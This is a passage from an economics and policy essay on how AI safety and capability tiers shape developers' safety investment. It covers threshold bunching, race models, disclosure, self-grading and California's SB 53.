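The developer therefore moves up only if the reward B for the better category is at least k(T − e0)²/2. A developer twice as far below the threshold needs four times the reward to move up.

Suppose five developers would do 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units of safety work without categories. With k = 1, T = 6 and B = 3, the reward justifies an increase of up to about 2.4 units.

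| Safety work without categories | Cost of reaching 6 | Safety work with the category |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Average 4.2 | | Average 4.8 |

The developers at 2 and 3 don't reach 6 units, and they don't do any extra work either, because a developer at 5.9 gets the same label as one at 2. The developers at 4 and 5 both do exactly 6 units, a pattern economists call bunching. The developer at 7 gets the reward for work it was already doing and gains nothing by doing more.

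Bunching leaves developers with no margin. If attackers find a new way around the safeguards and a developer's 6 units become worth only 5.5, it no longer qualifies for its class. An outsider who sees only the label cannot tell this developer from the one at 7.

### The same developers under an exact score

An exact score with a reward of 1 per unit raises the benefit of every unit of work by 1. With k = 1, each developer then does one more unit, and the average rises to 5.2, or to 4.7 if the reward is 0.5 per unit. The table compares these scores with thresholds at different heights, each with a reward of 3.

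| Scheme | Safety work by the five developers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 4.2 |
| Exact score, 1 per unit | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.2 |
| Exact score, 0.5 per unit | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Threshold at 4 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 7 | 4.8 |
| Threshold at 6 | 2, 3, 6, 6, 7 | 4.8 |
| Threshold at 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 4.4 |
| Thresholds at 4 and 8 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 8 | 5.0 |

The thresholds at 4 and 6 give the same average, but the lower one improves the two least careful developers and the higher one improves two in the middle. If the first few units of safety work prevent the most harm, the lower threshold is better. Only the developer that was already doing the most can reach the threshold at 8.

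Small changes in a threshold can matter a good deal. If the threshold is 5.4 instead of 6, the developer at 3 also finds it worthwhile to reach it, and the average is 5.04. The developers at 4 and 5 do less than they would with a threshold of 6, but the increase from the developer at 3 more than offsets this.

Replacing an exact score with a category can also reduce safety work. If the five developers went from an exact score worth 1 per unit to only a label with a threshold at 6, the developer starting from 4 would do one more unit of safety work and the one starting from 5 would do the same amount. The other three would each do one unit less.

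### When the reward depends on what outsiders infer

A fixed reward of 3 is a simplification. Customers, investors and regulators reward a class because of what they think it says about a developer's safety work. Suppose they know the mix of developers in the industry but not which developer is which, and they reward each developer by b for every unit of work they believe it does. Then:

B = b × (average work above the threshold − average work below it)

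With the threshold at 6 and b = 1, the developers above the threshold do 6, 6 and 7 units of work, an average of 6.33, and those below it do 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. The reward for reaching the threshold is the difference, 3.83. That is enough to move the developers that start from 4 and 5 up to 6, but not the one that starts from 3, so average work is again 4.8. The same outsiders would pay 1 per unit for an exact score, which would raise the average to 5.2. If b = 0.5, only the developer that starts from 5 moves up to 6, and average work is 4.4 with the category, compared with 4.7 with the exact score.

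The reward for crossing the line also depends on which developers cross it. Let b = 1.1, and treat each of the five developers as one of many like it, so that no single company can change what outsiders expect. If outsiders expect developers at 3 to stay below the line, the reward for crossing is 4.2. Crossing would cost those developers 4.5, so they stay below. If outsiders expect them to cross, only developers at 2 remain below, so the lower class looks worse and the reward rises to about 4.7. Developers at 3 then cross. Both outcomes are stable. Average safety work is 4.8 in the first and 5.4 in the second, compared with 5.3 under an exact score. The category can therefore lead to more or less safety work than the score, even with the same developers, costs and threshold.

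Prior beliefs affect the reward in a similar way: a good reputation that developers have not earned weakens their incentive to earn a better label. Suppose outsiders think well of the whole industry and assume that developers below the line do 5 units on average. Even if those above do 6.5, the reward with b = 1 is only 1.5, so the developer at 5 crosses the line but the one at 4 does not.

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) works out how the gap between the average quality of those that pass and those that fail changes as a certifier raises the threshold. It treats quality as fixed and measures it from 0 to 1. If low quality is most common, the gap grows as the threshold rises. In one example, it grows from one third when the threshold is near the bottom to two thirds when it is near the top. If high quality is most common, the gap shrinks. If most developers are in the middle,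 the gap usually shrinks at first and then grows. In that case, a threshold in the middle may carry little reward, even though many developers are close enough to cross it, because failing it is less of a disgrace than failing a very easy standard and passing it is less of a distinction than passing a very hard one.

Outsiders may also have their own information, from using a model or talking to its developer's staff. Harbaugh and To (2017) show in *False Modesty* that announcing good news can then make a company look bad, because among companies with good news, the weakest have the most reason to announce it. Companies may therefore keep quiet if the standard is easy or if outsiders already think well of them. For example, a respected AI developer might gain nothing from announcing that it had met a basic safety standard. When standards are difficult or finely divided, or when outsiders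 expect little, the only equilibrium is for every company with good news to disclose it.

### When coarse grades produce more effort

In the five-developer example, the exact score usually did better. But economists have found conditions under which a certifier that wants the highest quality should withhold some information. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) shows that when producers choose their own quality, simple systems such as pass-fail rules and minimum standards are optimal under standard assumptions.

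Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, extends this work with a model in which a company knows its own ability and chooses its quality, which costs less if its ability is higher. The market then pays a price equal to the quality it believes the company chose. If quality q costs q²/2 divided by ability, a company that receives an exact score chooses a quality equal to its ability. Five companies with abilities of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 would therefore have an average quality of 4.2.

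Now suppose the certifier publishes exact scores only from 6 upwards. A company that scores below 6 earns nothing from its work, so the company with ability 2 chooses a quality of 0. The company with ability 3 would spend 6 to reach a quality of 6 and would earn 6 in return, so it is just willing to do it. Those with abilities 4 and 5 also choose 6, and the best company still chooses 7. The average quality rises to 5. If the certifier published only whether a company reached 6, the best company would drop to 6 as well, and the average would be 4.8.

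Withholding scores works better here than in the earlier example because these companies have no reason to invest except reputation. A company that won't reach the threshold of 6 does nothing, and outsiders know this, so the reward for reaching it is the full 6. AI developers have other reasons to do safety work, including avoiding lawsuits and damage to their own systems. Outsiders who know this will not assume that a developer below the threshold has done nothing, so the reward for crossing it will be smaller.

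The best standard also depends on how ability is spread across companies. Xiao first considers fixed rules, which always give the same quality the same rating. If most companies are near one typical level of ability, the best fixed rule is to publish exact scores above a minimum. If the least able companies are the most common, the minimum should be low enough for every company to reach, since excluding many of them would reduce quality too much. If the most able companies are the most common, a demanding pass-fail test does as well as exact scores above a minimum. Zapechelnyuk had already shown that pass-fail is optimal in a narrower case. With these costs, that case is one where the most able company is at most twice as able as the least able.

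Random publication can do better still if companies of middling ability are scarce. A certifier could give a seal to every company that meets the minimum and publish detailed assessments of only some of them, chosen at random. Weaker companies would then invest for the chance of sharing a seal with better ones, and the best would invest for the chance that the certifier publishes their scores. An industry with a few leading AI developers, many weak ones and few in between would come closest to this case.

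Coarse grades can also encourage effort when people care about rank. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, find that students who mainly want to do better than their classmates often work hardest for grades of A, B and C, not exact marks. Suppose one developer would score 75 with little effort and 85 with a lot, and its only rival cannot score more than 60. Exact scores put the stronger developer ahead either way, so it has no reason to make the effort. If the top class starts at 80, the stronger developer has to make the effort to be ranked above its rival. When abilities differ widely, their best scheme awards fewer As than there are top students. They also find that fixed standards motivate students better than grading on a curve, as long as luck affects each student's score separately.

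*Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) studies institutions that choose among applicants without using prices. It finds the pattern in the first table, in which applicants just below the cutoff invest, those above it invest less, and applicants bunch at the line. Pass-fail selection is still optimal in its model, because gentler rules reject some applicants who have invested and discourage others at the bottom. *Sorting and Grading* (2022) finds that schools get the most effort from students with one of two particular pass-fail rules, and that the better rule depends on the students' average ability. A threshold that works for the leading AI developers could therefore be wrong for smaller companies.

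A certifier does not always need coarse grades to get these results. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier raises the quality that sellers provide, though not to the level they would choose if buyers could see quality for themselves. The certifier can achieve its best result with either full disclosure or partial, noisy disclosure. Xiao points out that in models like this one, fees can provide the incentives that the ratings otherwise would. The case for using coarse grades to motivate effort is strongest when the certifier has no money to offer or withhold.

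All these results depend on effort being valuable in itself. *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) instead assumes that effort helps people get a better label but doesn't improve quality. In the model, each boundary between categories has a price, which is the extra reward for crossing it multiplied by "mimicry pressure". This pressure is high when many people are above the boundary and those just below could copy them cheaply. In the earlier testing example, the reward was 10, low-risk developers were 60 per cent of the market, and a week of testing cost them half as much as it cost high-risk developers. The price of the boundary was therefore 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3, which is also the average amount developers spent on testing.

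Whitmeyer finds that exact certification wastes effort and that giving a small group at the bottom the same category is always an improvement. The people in that group are so similar that little information is lost, and everyone above them can spend less to stand out. For AI developers, the same change would be a loss if the spending it removed had been making models safer.

### Getting developers to take part

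Harbaugh and Rasmusen give another reason for coarse grades, which applies even if the certifier cares only about informing the public. Applying for a certificate takes time and money, and a mediocre company may not want to pay for an exact score that shows it is mediocre. A simple pass groups it with better companies, so it has more reason to apply.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an application costs 0.4. With exact scores, only companies with quality of at least 0.8 apply, which is one in five. With a pass mark of 0.5, half of them apply. The public's average squared error in judging quality falls from about 0.043 to 0.021, because what it learns about the extra applicants outweighs the detail it loses about the best companies. An "honours" scheme, which gives a pass to companies between 0.4 and 0.8 and publishes exact scores above that, cuts the error further, to about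 0.011. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that either pass-fail or honours is always the most informative scheme under their assumptions.

This argument applies only to voluntary certification. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries and found only 5 with exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels in their data were finely graded or exact. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. If the law required AI developers to report, a regulator would no longer have this reason to accept only a category.

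Harbaugh and Rasmusen treat each company's quality as fixed, so they do not model safety investment. But in the five-developer example, participation affects investment because a developer that doesn't report can't be rewarded for a better class.

### Rewarding work above the threshold

A certifier can also reward developers for going beyond the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator bar any AI model below a safety threshold and pair the remaining models at random. The developer of the safer model in each pair receives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer has to decide how much to spend on safety without knowing how much the premium is worth to its rivals, and it can't recover the money if it loses.

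If a regulator only sets a minimum, a developer has no reason to exceed it. Bornstein and colleagues prove that developers do exceed it under their scheme, and in their experiments compliance was about 20 per cent higher than with a minimum alone. They assume that the regulator can place every model on a single scale of compliance and that more compliance always costs more. The regulator must also be able to see fine differences between models, which a published category hides.

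A threshold can fail if it applies to only some of the companies involved. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, one company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it. A low safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, but a minimum for both companies can make it safer.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to inputs, such as how much a company has invested, or to results. Camboni and Carnehl find that tests of inputs can encourage investment but are fragile. They guarantee nothing about the outcome, and the market can settle into an equilibrium in which nobody invests. Their best pass-fail test offers two ways to pass. A company can meet a high standard for results, or meet a lower one and also show that it has made a required investment. An AI safety level could work similarly. A developer could pass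 with safeguards that withstand very determined attacks, or with safeguards that withstand ordinary attacks if it also maintains a set amount of monitoring.

### When a higher tier means more danger

OpenAI's High and Critical classes measure dangerous capability, so a higher class brings duties instead of a reward. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes similar legal thresholds, which it defines as rules that compare some quantity with a set value and place those above it under more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 computing operations in training, and a 2023 order by US President Joe Biden set one at 10^26.

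The earlier formula also applies when a developer limits a model's capability to stay below a threshold. Suppose a developer plans a model with capability c0, and keeping it just below the threshold T would cost k(c0 − T)²/2 in lost revenue. The developer limits the model if the duties above the threshold would cost more than that.

Suppose four planned models have capabilities of 5, 7, 8 and 9, with k = 1, T = 6 and duties that cost 3. Holding back would cost 0.5 for the model at 7, 2 for the one at 8 and 4.5 for the one at 9. The developers of the models at 7 and 8 therefore stop just short of 6, while the developer of the model at 9 builds it as planned and accepts the duties. Suppose also that a model's possible harm equals its capability, and that the required safeguards prevent half of that harm.

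| Planned capability | Harm with no threshold | Harm if nobody holds back | Harm if developers hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.5 | About 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | About 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 29 | 17 | About 21.5 |

The threshold still reduces harm when two developers keep their models just below it, because those models are less capable than planned. But only one developer then pays for the required safeguards instead of three, so spending on them falls from 9 to 3. The two models are also more dangerous than they would have been above the threshold with safeguards.

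Holding back reduces danger only if the threshold is based on a good measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says useful thresholds have to be a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. A developer that plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations in training could get below a limit of 10^26 by cutting about a sixth of those operations. It could then try to recover the lost ability by other means, such as better data or more computing power when customers use the model. The model would be in the lower tier but might be just as dangerous.

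Changing a model's classification may cost a developer even less than changing the model. Suppose a developer can spend 1 to argue that a borderline test result falls below the threshold, and the argument always succeeds. The developers of the models at 8 and 9 would both do this, because it costs them less than holding back or accepting the duties. The developer of the model at 7 would still hold back, because that costs it only 0.5. No developer would then pay for the required safeguards, and total harm would be about 28, almost as much as with no threshold.

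Smaller steps weaken these incentives. If crossing 6 brought duties that cost only 1.5, and further duties began at a much higher level, the developer of the model at 8 would no longer hold back. Google DeepMind's practice of applying some protections before a model reaches a critical level has a similar effect, because less changes when the model reaches that level.

Some customers may also pay more for a model in a higher capability class, as a security firm might for one rated Critical. If the label is worth 2 to the developer and the duties cost 3, the developer loses only 1 by crossing the threshold. The developer of the model at 7 would still hold back, but the developer of the model at 8 would not. If the label were worth more than the duties cost, a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to make its model more dangerous.

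## How do rivals respond when a developer reports its tier?

When a developer reports its capability tier, competitors learn how far it has come, as do customers and regulators. A rival that believes it is nearly level may cut safety work to get ahead, while one that learns it is far behind may see little point in trying to catch up.

### Decisiveness and the two effects of revealing capability

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Similar reasoning can apply to companies.

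Each player starts with a fixed research capability x, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort away from performance, so a player's net performance is k = x − s. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the technology works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At η = 1, a player gains nothing from its rival's success. A disaster leaves both players with nothing.

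Luck also affects who wins. Player 1's chance of winning is:

e^(m × k1) / (e^(m × k1) + e^(m × k2))

Emery-Xu and colleagues call m the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each player has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As m rises, a small lead in performance makes winning more and more likely.

Suppose that η = 1 and both players know they are exactly level. If one player lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that reduction, and winning is worth s. It also loses half the reduction, because it wins half the time and its technology is now less safe. The gain and loss balance when s × m/4 = 1/2, so s = 2/m, up to a maximum of 1.

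| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.2 | Safety chosen by two players who know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.1 |

At m = 10, players who know they are equally capable face an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If they know that one leads by one unit of capability, the leader can maintain a safety level of about 0.9, and the risk falls to about 18 per cent. Revealing capabilities can therefore reduce the danger if it shows players that they are far apart, or increase it if it shows them that they are close.

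To find out which effect is larger, Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which neither player knows any capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. Having no knowledge is never more dangerous than having private knowledge. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on decisiveness, m. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous when m is below about 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the main benefit of public knowledge is that weak players stop taking risks in a race they are unlikely to win. When small leads decide the race, the danger from close rivals outweighs that benefit.

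They illustrate this with two cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief with unsupported boasts. The United States built missiles rapidly and by 1961 had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible information might have prevented some of that race. In the second case, credible information sped up a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases show how the two effects could work, but they are weak tests of the model because many other things drove both races.

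Decisiveness is also hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low for novel technologies and high for new versions of existing ones. If developers now improve their AI models mainly by extending methods that already work, that would suggest decisiveness is high, which would make publicity more dangerous. A surprise discovery by a developer that had fallen behind would suggest decisiveness is lower.

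The model omits two choices that matter for safety spending. A player cannot respond to a report by raising its total budget, because it divides a fixed effort between safety and performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues also take the flow of information as given and leave the choice to disclose for later research. A real developer could announce a high tier to discourage rivals or keep quiet to avoid alarming them.

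### Why an earlier model found information more dangerous

Emery-Xu and colleagues built on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which found that information generally increases the danger of an AI race. The 2013 paper models the extreme case of decisiveness, in which luck plays no part and the team with the highest net performance always wins.

Suppose there are two teams. If both know each other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.8 allows safety of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, because at any higher level the laggard could profitably overtake by taking more risk. If each team knows only its own capability, its safety is that capability divided by 1 plus enmity, again up to 1. Stronger teams are then safer because they expect to win anyway. The formulas give these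 risks of disaster:

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row, since a team that doesn't know its own strength has less reason to take risks. Public knowledge is the most dangerous in the second and fourth rows. With private knowledge, a race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, while with public knowledge they only need to be close in strength. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. The third row is an exception. Armstrong and colleagues noted that public knowledge can be safer than private when enmity and μ are both low.

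In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues object that, contrary to the earlier model's prediction, leading AI laboratories regularly published their capability results and still invested significantly in safety. They argue that when the path of development is uncertain, cutting corners is unlikely to be worth the risk. The laboratories' behavior is consistent with a moderately decisive race, but they may also have invested in safety for reasons outside either model, such as avoiding lawsuits.

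They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's technology can fail too, each player benefits less from its own safety work, so it does less. This matters for AI because several developers can release dangerous models at about the same time.

### What rivals learn from a broad tier

Neither model includes tiers. In both, players know either a capability's exact value or only the range it comes from. The effect of a tier is therefore an inference from the models, and it is simplest to work out in the earlier model, where the better performer always wins.

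Suppose capability runs from 0 to 2, enmity is 1, and a threshold at 1 separates a lower tier from an upper one. Developer A has a capability of 1.95 and developer B has 1.05. Both report the upper tier, although A is far ahead.

| What the developers know | A's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | 0.975 | 2.5% |
| Their own capability and both tiers | 0.475 | 52.5% |
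| Both capabilities exactly | 0.9 | 10% |

Without reports, developer A expects to win easily because few rivals could be as strong. From B's reported tier, A learns that B is also strong, but not that B is near the bottom of the tier. Only differences in capability matter in this model, so the two developers act as if they were in a smaller race that runs from 1 to 2. An exact score would have shown A that it had a comfortable lead.

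In this example, reporting tiers does not lower the average risk across all pairs of developers. The average risk is two thirds when two developers share a tier. If capabilities are spread evenly, half of all pairs share a tier, so these pairs alone bring the overall risk to one third. That equals the risk without reports, and any disasters between developers in different tiers would add to it. Tiers half as wide would raise the average risk within a tier to 83 per cent, because developers in the same tier would know they were closer together. A single tier covering every developer would leave the risk the same as without reports.

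A threshold can also make close rivals look far apart. If the threshold is 1, a developer at 1.02 reports the upper tier and one at 0.98 reports the lower tier, though they are almost level. The first may relax even though the second is close enough to overtake it by cutting corners on safety.

These figures overstate the danger if luck plays a large part in the race. They are also calculated as if rivals had no other information. Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves and learn more than they would from its tier. They therefore learn most from a tier when it describes a model the developer has not yet released.

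### When developers want to slow down together

Knowledge of unreleased models has a different value when rivals are trying to restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can race ahead or keep pace with safety research. Each would accept the slower pace if its rival did too, and threatens to race if the other does. In one version, firms see a rival's capability only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm that races ahead build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

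With one set of invented values in the formulas, keeping to the slower pace forever is worth 0.40 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once and 0.44 if it never does, so with these values the slower pace lasts only if firms notice cheating soon enough. If the danger is low, firms race even when they can see everything their rivals do. If it is high enough, they can sustain restraint however long they take to notice cheating.

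Reporting promptly on unreleased models could shorten the delay, although Fudenberg and Koh do not study tiers. A broad tier would help less than a detailed report, because a firm could advance a long way without changing tiers.

Faster information can also make restraint harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop development permanently but are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. When trust is moderate, quicker news of a rival's stop can at first tempt each firm to keep going until the other stops. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when the news travels faster still. This result concerns visible decisions to stop, so it applies more directly to an announced pause than to a published tier.

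Rivals may not match a developer's delay even when they can see it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. In its illustrative scenario, they pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Publishing every capability finding immediately would produce the same pace as the common rule, because no laboratory could get ahead. Reporting a tier does not have this effect, because it reveals a lead without sharing the knowledge behind it. Gan holds safety effort fixed, so the results do not predict safety budgets.

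### Warnings that rivals may not believe

The race models assume that rivals believe what they learn. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* drops this assumption. A laboratory could gain an advantage by frightening its rival into a costly safety project, so the rival has reason to suspect that the laboratory's evidence exaggerates the risk.

Suspicion can stop a rival from acting on a laboratory's warning. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of imminent danger and will fund a safety project if the chance reaches 50 per cent. An honest laboratory would find alarming evidence in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of safe ones. Its warning raises the rival's estimate to 67 per cent, and the rival acts. If the rival suspects that the laboratory picks out its worst results, and so could produce equally alarming evidence in 60 per cent of safe cases, the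 same warning raises the estimate to only 25 per cent, and the rival does not act.

In the early-warning model, this loss of trust occurs when laboratories disclose selectively to make a warning look more severe. The model also produces what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. In the example, a rival that waited for 80 per cent certainty would ignore even the honest warning.

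Warnings are most credible when rivals are nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. The leading developer's warning may matter most, but its rivals may not yet have a comparable model to test. Reporting only a tier makes this problem worse, because competitors don't get the results they would need to check it. The report may also look self-serving. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government action to slow AI have said such action could mainly protect established companies.

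### The race to the top

Visible good practice might instead push rivals to do more. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, call this a "race to the top", in which a developer sets an example and its competitors match it because they don't want to look less responsible.

The most direct evidence for this argument is that safety policies have spread since Anthropic introduced its own in 2023. But developers may have been responding to governments or public concern, and a written policy costs much less than the safeguards it describes. Developers have also weakened commitments because of competitors.

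In a more recent case, Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the leaders of several rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, however, and in January both Hassabis and Amodei had said only that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it.

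An experiment gives some indirect support to both kinds of race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps but carried a growing risk of a setback. The 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this pattern was statistically weaker.

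Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data failed to support their preregistered predictions, so the findings need another test. Participants also saw exactly what their opponents chose, whereas a capability tier such as Critical shows rivals how far a developer has come but gives them no safety practice to copy. Anthropic's ASL-3 does describe protections that a competitor could match, but a move to it also suggests a more capable model, so the announcement could encourage rivals both to improve their safeguards and to speed up.

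## What changes when developers grade themselves, and when law or auditors step in?

In the examples so far, someone reliable assigned the grades. But AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, run many of the tests and announce the results themselves. They can grade themselves truthfully, generously or falsely, or publish nothing.

### Why silence might not last

Customers who know that a developer could have reported a good result may take its silence as a bad sign. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this reasoning can lead all sellers except the worst to disclose, which economists call unravelling.

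Suppose safety comes in four levels, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with a quarter of developers at each. Customers pay a developer $1 million times the level they expect it to have. Reports are free and customers can check them, so a developer can only report its true level or stay silent.

| Developers still silent | What customers pay each of them | What the best of them would earn by reporting |
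|---|---|---|
| Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Level 1 | 1 | 1 |

If no developer reports its level, customers pay the average, 2.5. Developers at level 4 earn more by reporting. Customers then know that the silent developers are at levels 1 to 3 and pay them only 2, so developers at level 3 report as well. Developers at level 2 follow for the same reason. That leaves only developers at level 1, who earn 1 whether they report or not.

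Unravelling also rewards safety work. Each step up earns another $1 million, even for a developer at the bottom, and no law has to require reporting.

### When some developers stay silent

Now suppose a report costs 0.8, because the developer has to run tests and pay lawyers to read the results. A developer at level 3 still reports, since it keeps 2.2 and would earn at most 2 by staying silent. A developer at level 2 would keep only 1.2 by reporting, so it joins the level 1 developers in staying silent and earns 1.5. If a report costs 1.2, only developers at level 4 report.

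The reward for safety work disappears first at the lowest levels. With a cost of 0.8, a developer earns 1.5 both before and after improving from level 1 to level 2, so it gains nothing. A developer that improves from level 2 to level 3 still gains 0.7, instead of 1.

Fear of lawsuits can have the same effect even if reports are free to prepare. A written admission of weak safeguards could help someone suing the developer after an accident. If the expected legal cost of reporting is 0 at level 4, 0.4 at level 3, 0.8 at level 2 and 1.2 at level 1, developers at the two lower levels again don't report.

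Unravelling also fails if customers don't wonder why a developer is silent. If they pay every silent developer the overall average of 2.5, those at levels 1 and 2 have no reason to report. Unravelling can fail even when customers are suspicious, if some developers are silent only because they haven't run the tests. Suppose this is true of half the developers at each level. Developers with poor results can hide among them, and customers pay a silent developer about 2.2, which is more than a developer at level 2 would earn by reporting.

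A developer's silence is even harder to interpret when the category measures dangerous capability. A regulator might suspect the model is too dangerous to describe, while a customer who wants a powerful model might suspect it is weak.

In a law passed in 2025, California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that some of this voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

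*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests encouraging voluntary reporting by giving developers access to others' safety information only if they contribute their own. The proposed reports would go to governments, other developers and independent experts, but the same principle could support public reporting. If access to other developers' information were worth 0.5, the net cost of a report in the example would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and the developers at level 2 would report too.

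### False and lenient grades

Customers can suspect the worst of a developer that reports no safety class, but they may act on false information if it claims a class it hasn't reached.

Suppose a better class is worth 10 to a developer. Outsiders detect a false claim with probability q, and the developer then loses 30 through fines, lost contracts and damaged reputation. If the developer keeps the 10 even when caught, a false claim earns 10 − 30q on average, which is worthwhile when q is below one third. If it also loses the 10 when caught, a false claim earns 10 − 40q on average, which is worthwhile when q is below one quarter.

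The developer could also earn the class honestly by doing safety work that costs C. In the version where it keeps the 10, it earns 10 − C by doing the work and 10 − 30q by lying, so it does the work only if C is below 30q. It also never spends more than 10, because that is what the class is worth.

| Chance of detection | Most the developer will spend to reach the class honestly |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 |
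| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 6 |
| One third or more | 10 |

If a lie has a 0.1 chance of being detected, a class worth 10 units leads to at most 3 units of safety work. Raising the class's value to 20 would not increase that amount, because a developer who can get the class without doing the work would gain as much from the raise by lying as by being honest.

Kolt and colleagues argue that reporting would give less cautious developers a reason to invest more in safety. Their argument assumes that outside experts can verify developers' claims, which in the example means that q is high.

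A lenient grade is harder to punish than a false one. A developer might choose an easy test, set its threshold for danger very high, or settle every doubt in its own favour, and then report the result accurately. An investigator who saw all the evidence might disagree with the grade but could not call it a lie. The developer would get the full reward at almost no risk, much like the one in an earlier example that argued a borderline result down to the lower tier.

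### What the law makes developers publish

Four sets of rules now cover this reporting, and they differ in whether they ask for a category, a framework or an outside check.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. The thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a company can comply without tiers.

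When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do so in a system card. The law sets no common scale or minimum level of detail, so one company could publish test scores while another gives little more than a tier. The public sees even less about models that a company uses internally. The company sends summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for that use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

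SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception could protect many lenient grades as well as honest mistakes. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to it. If a better safety classification were worth $10 million to a developer, a single $1 million fine would not deter a false claim even if detection were certain. Most of the deterrence would have to come from customers, investors and other lawsuits.

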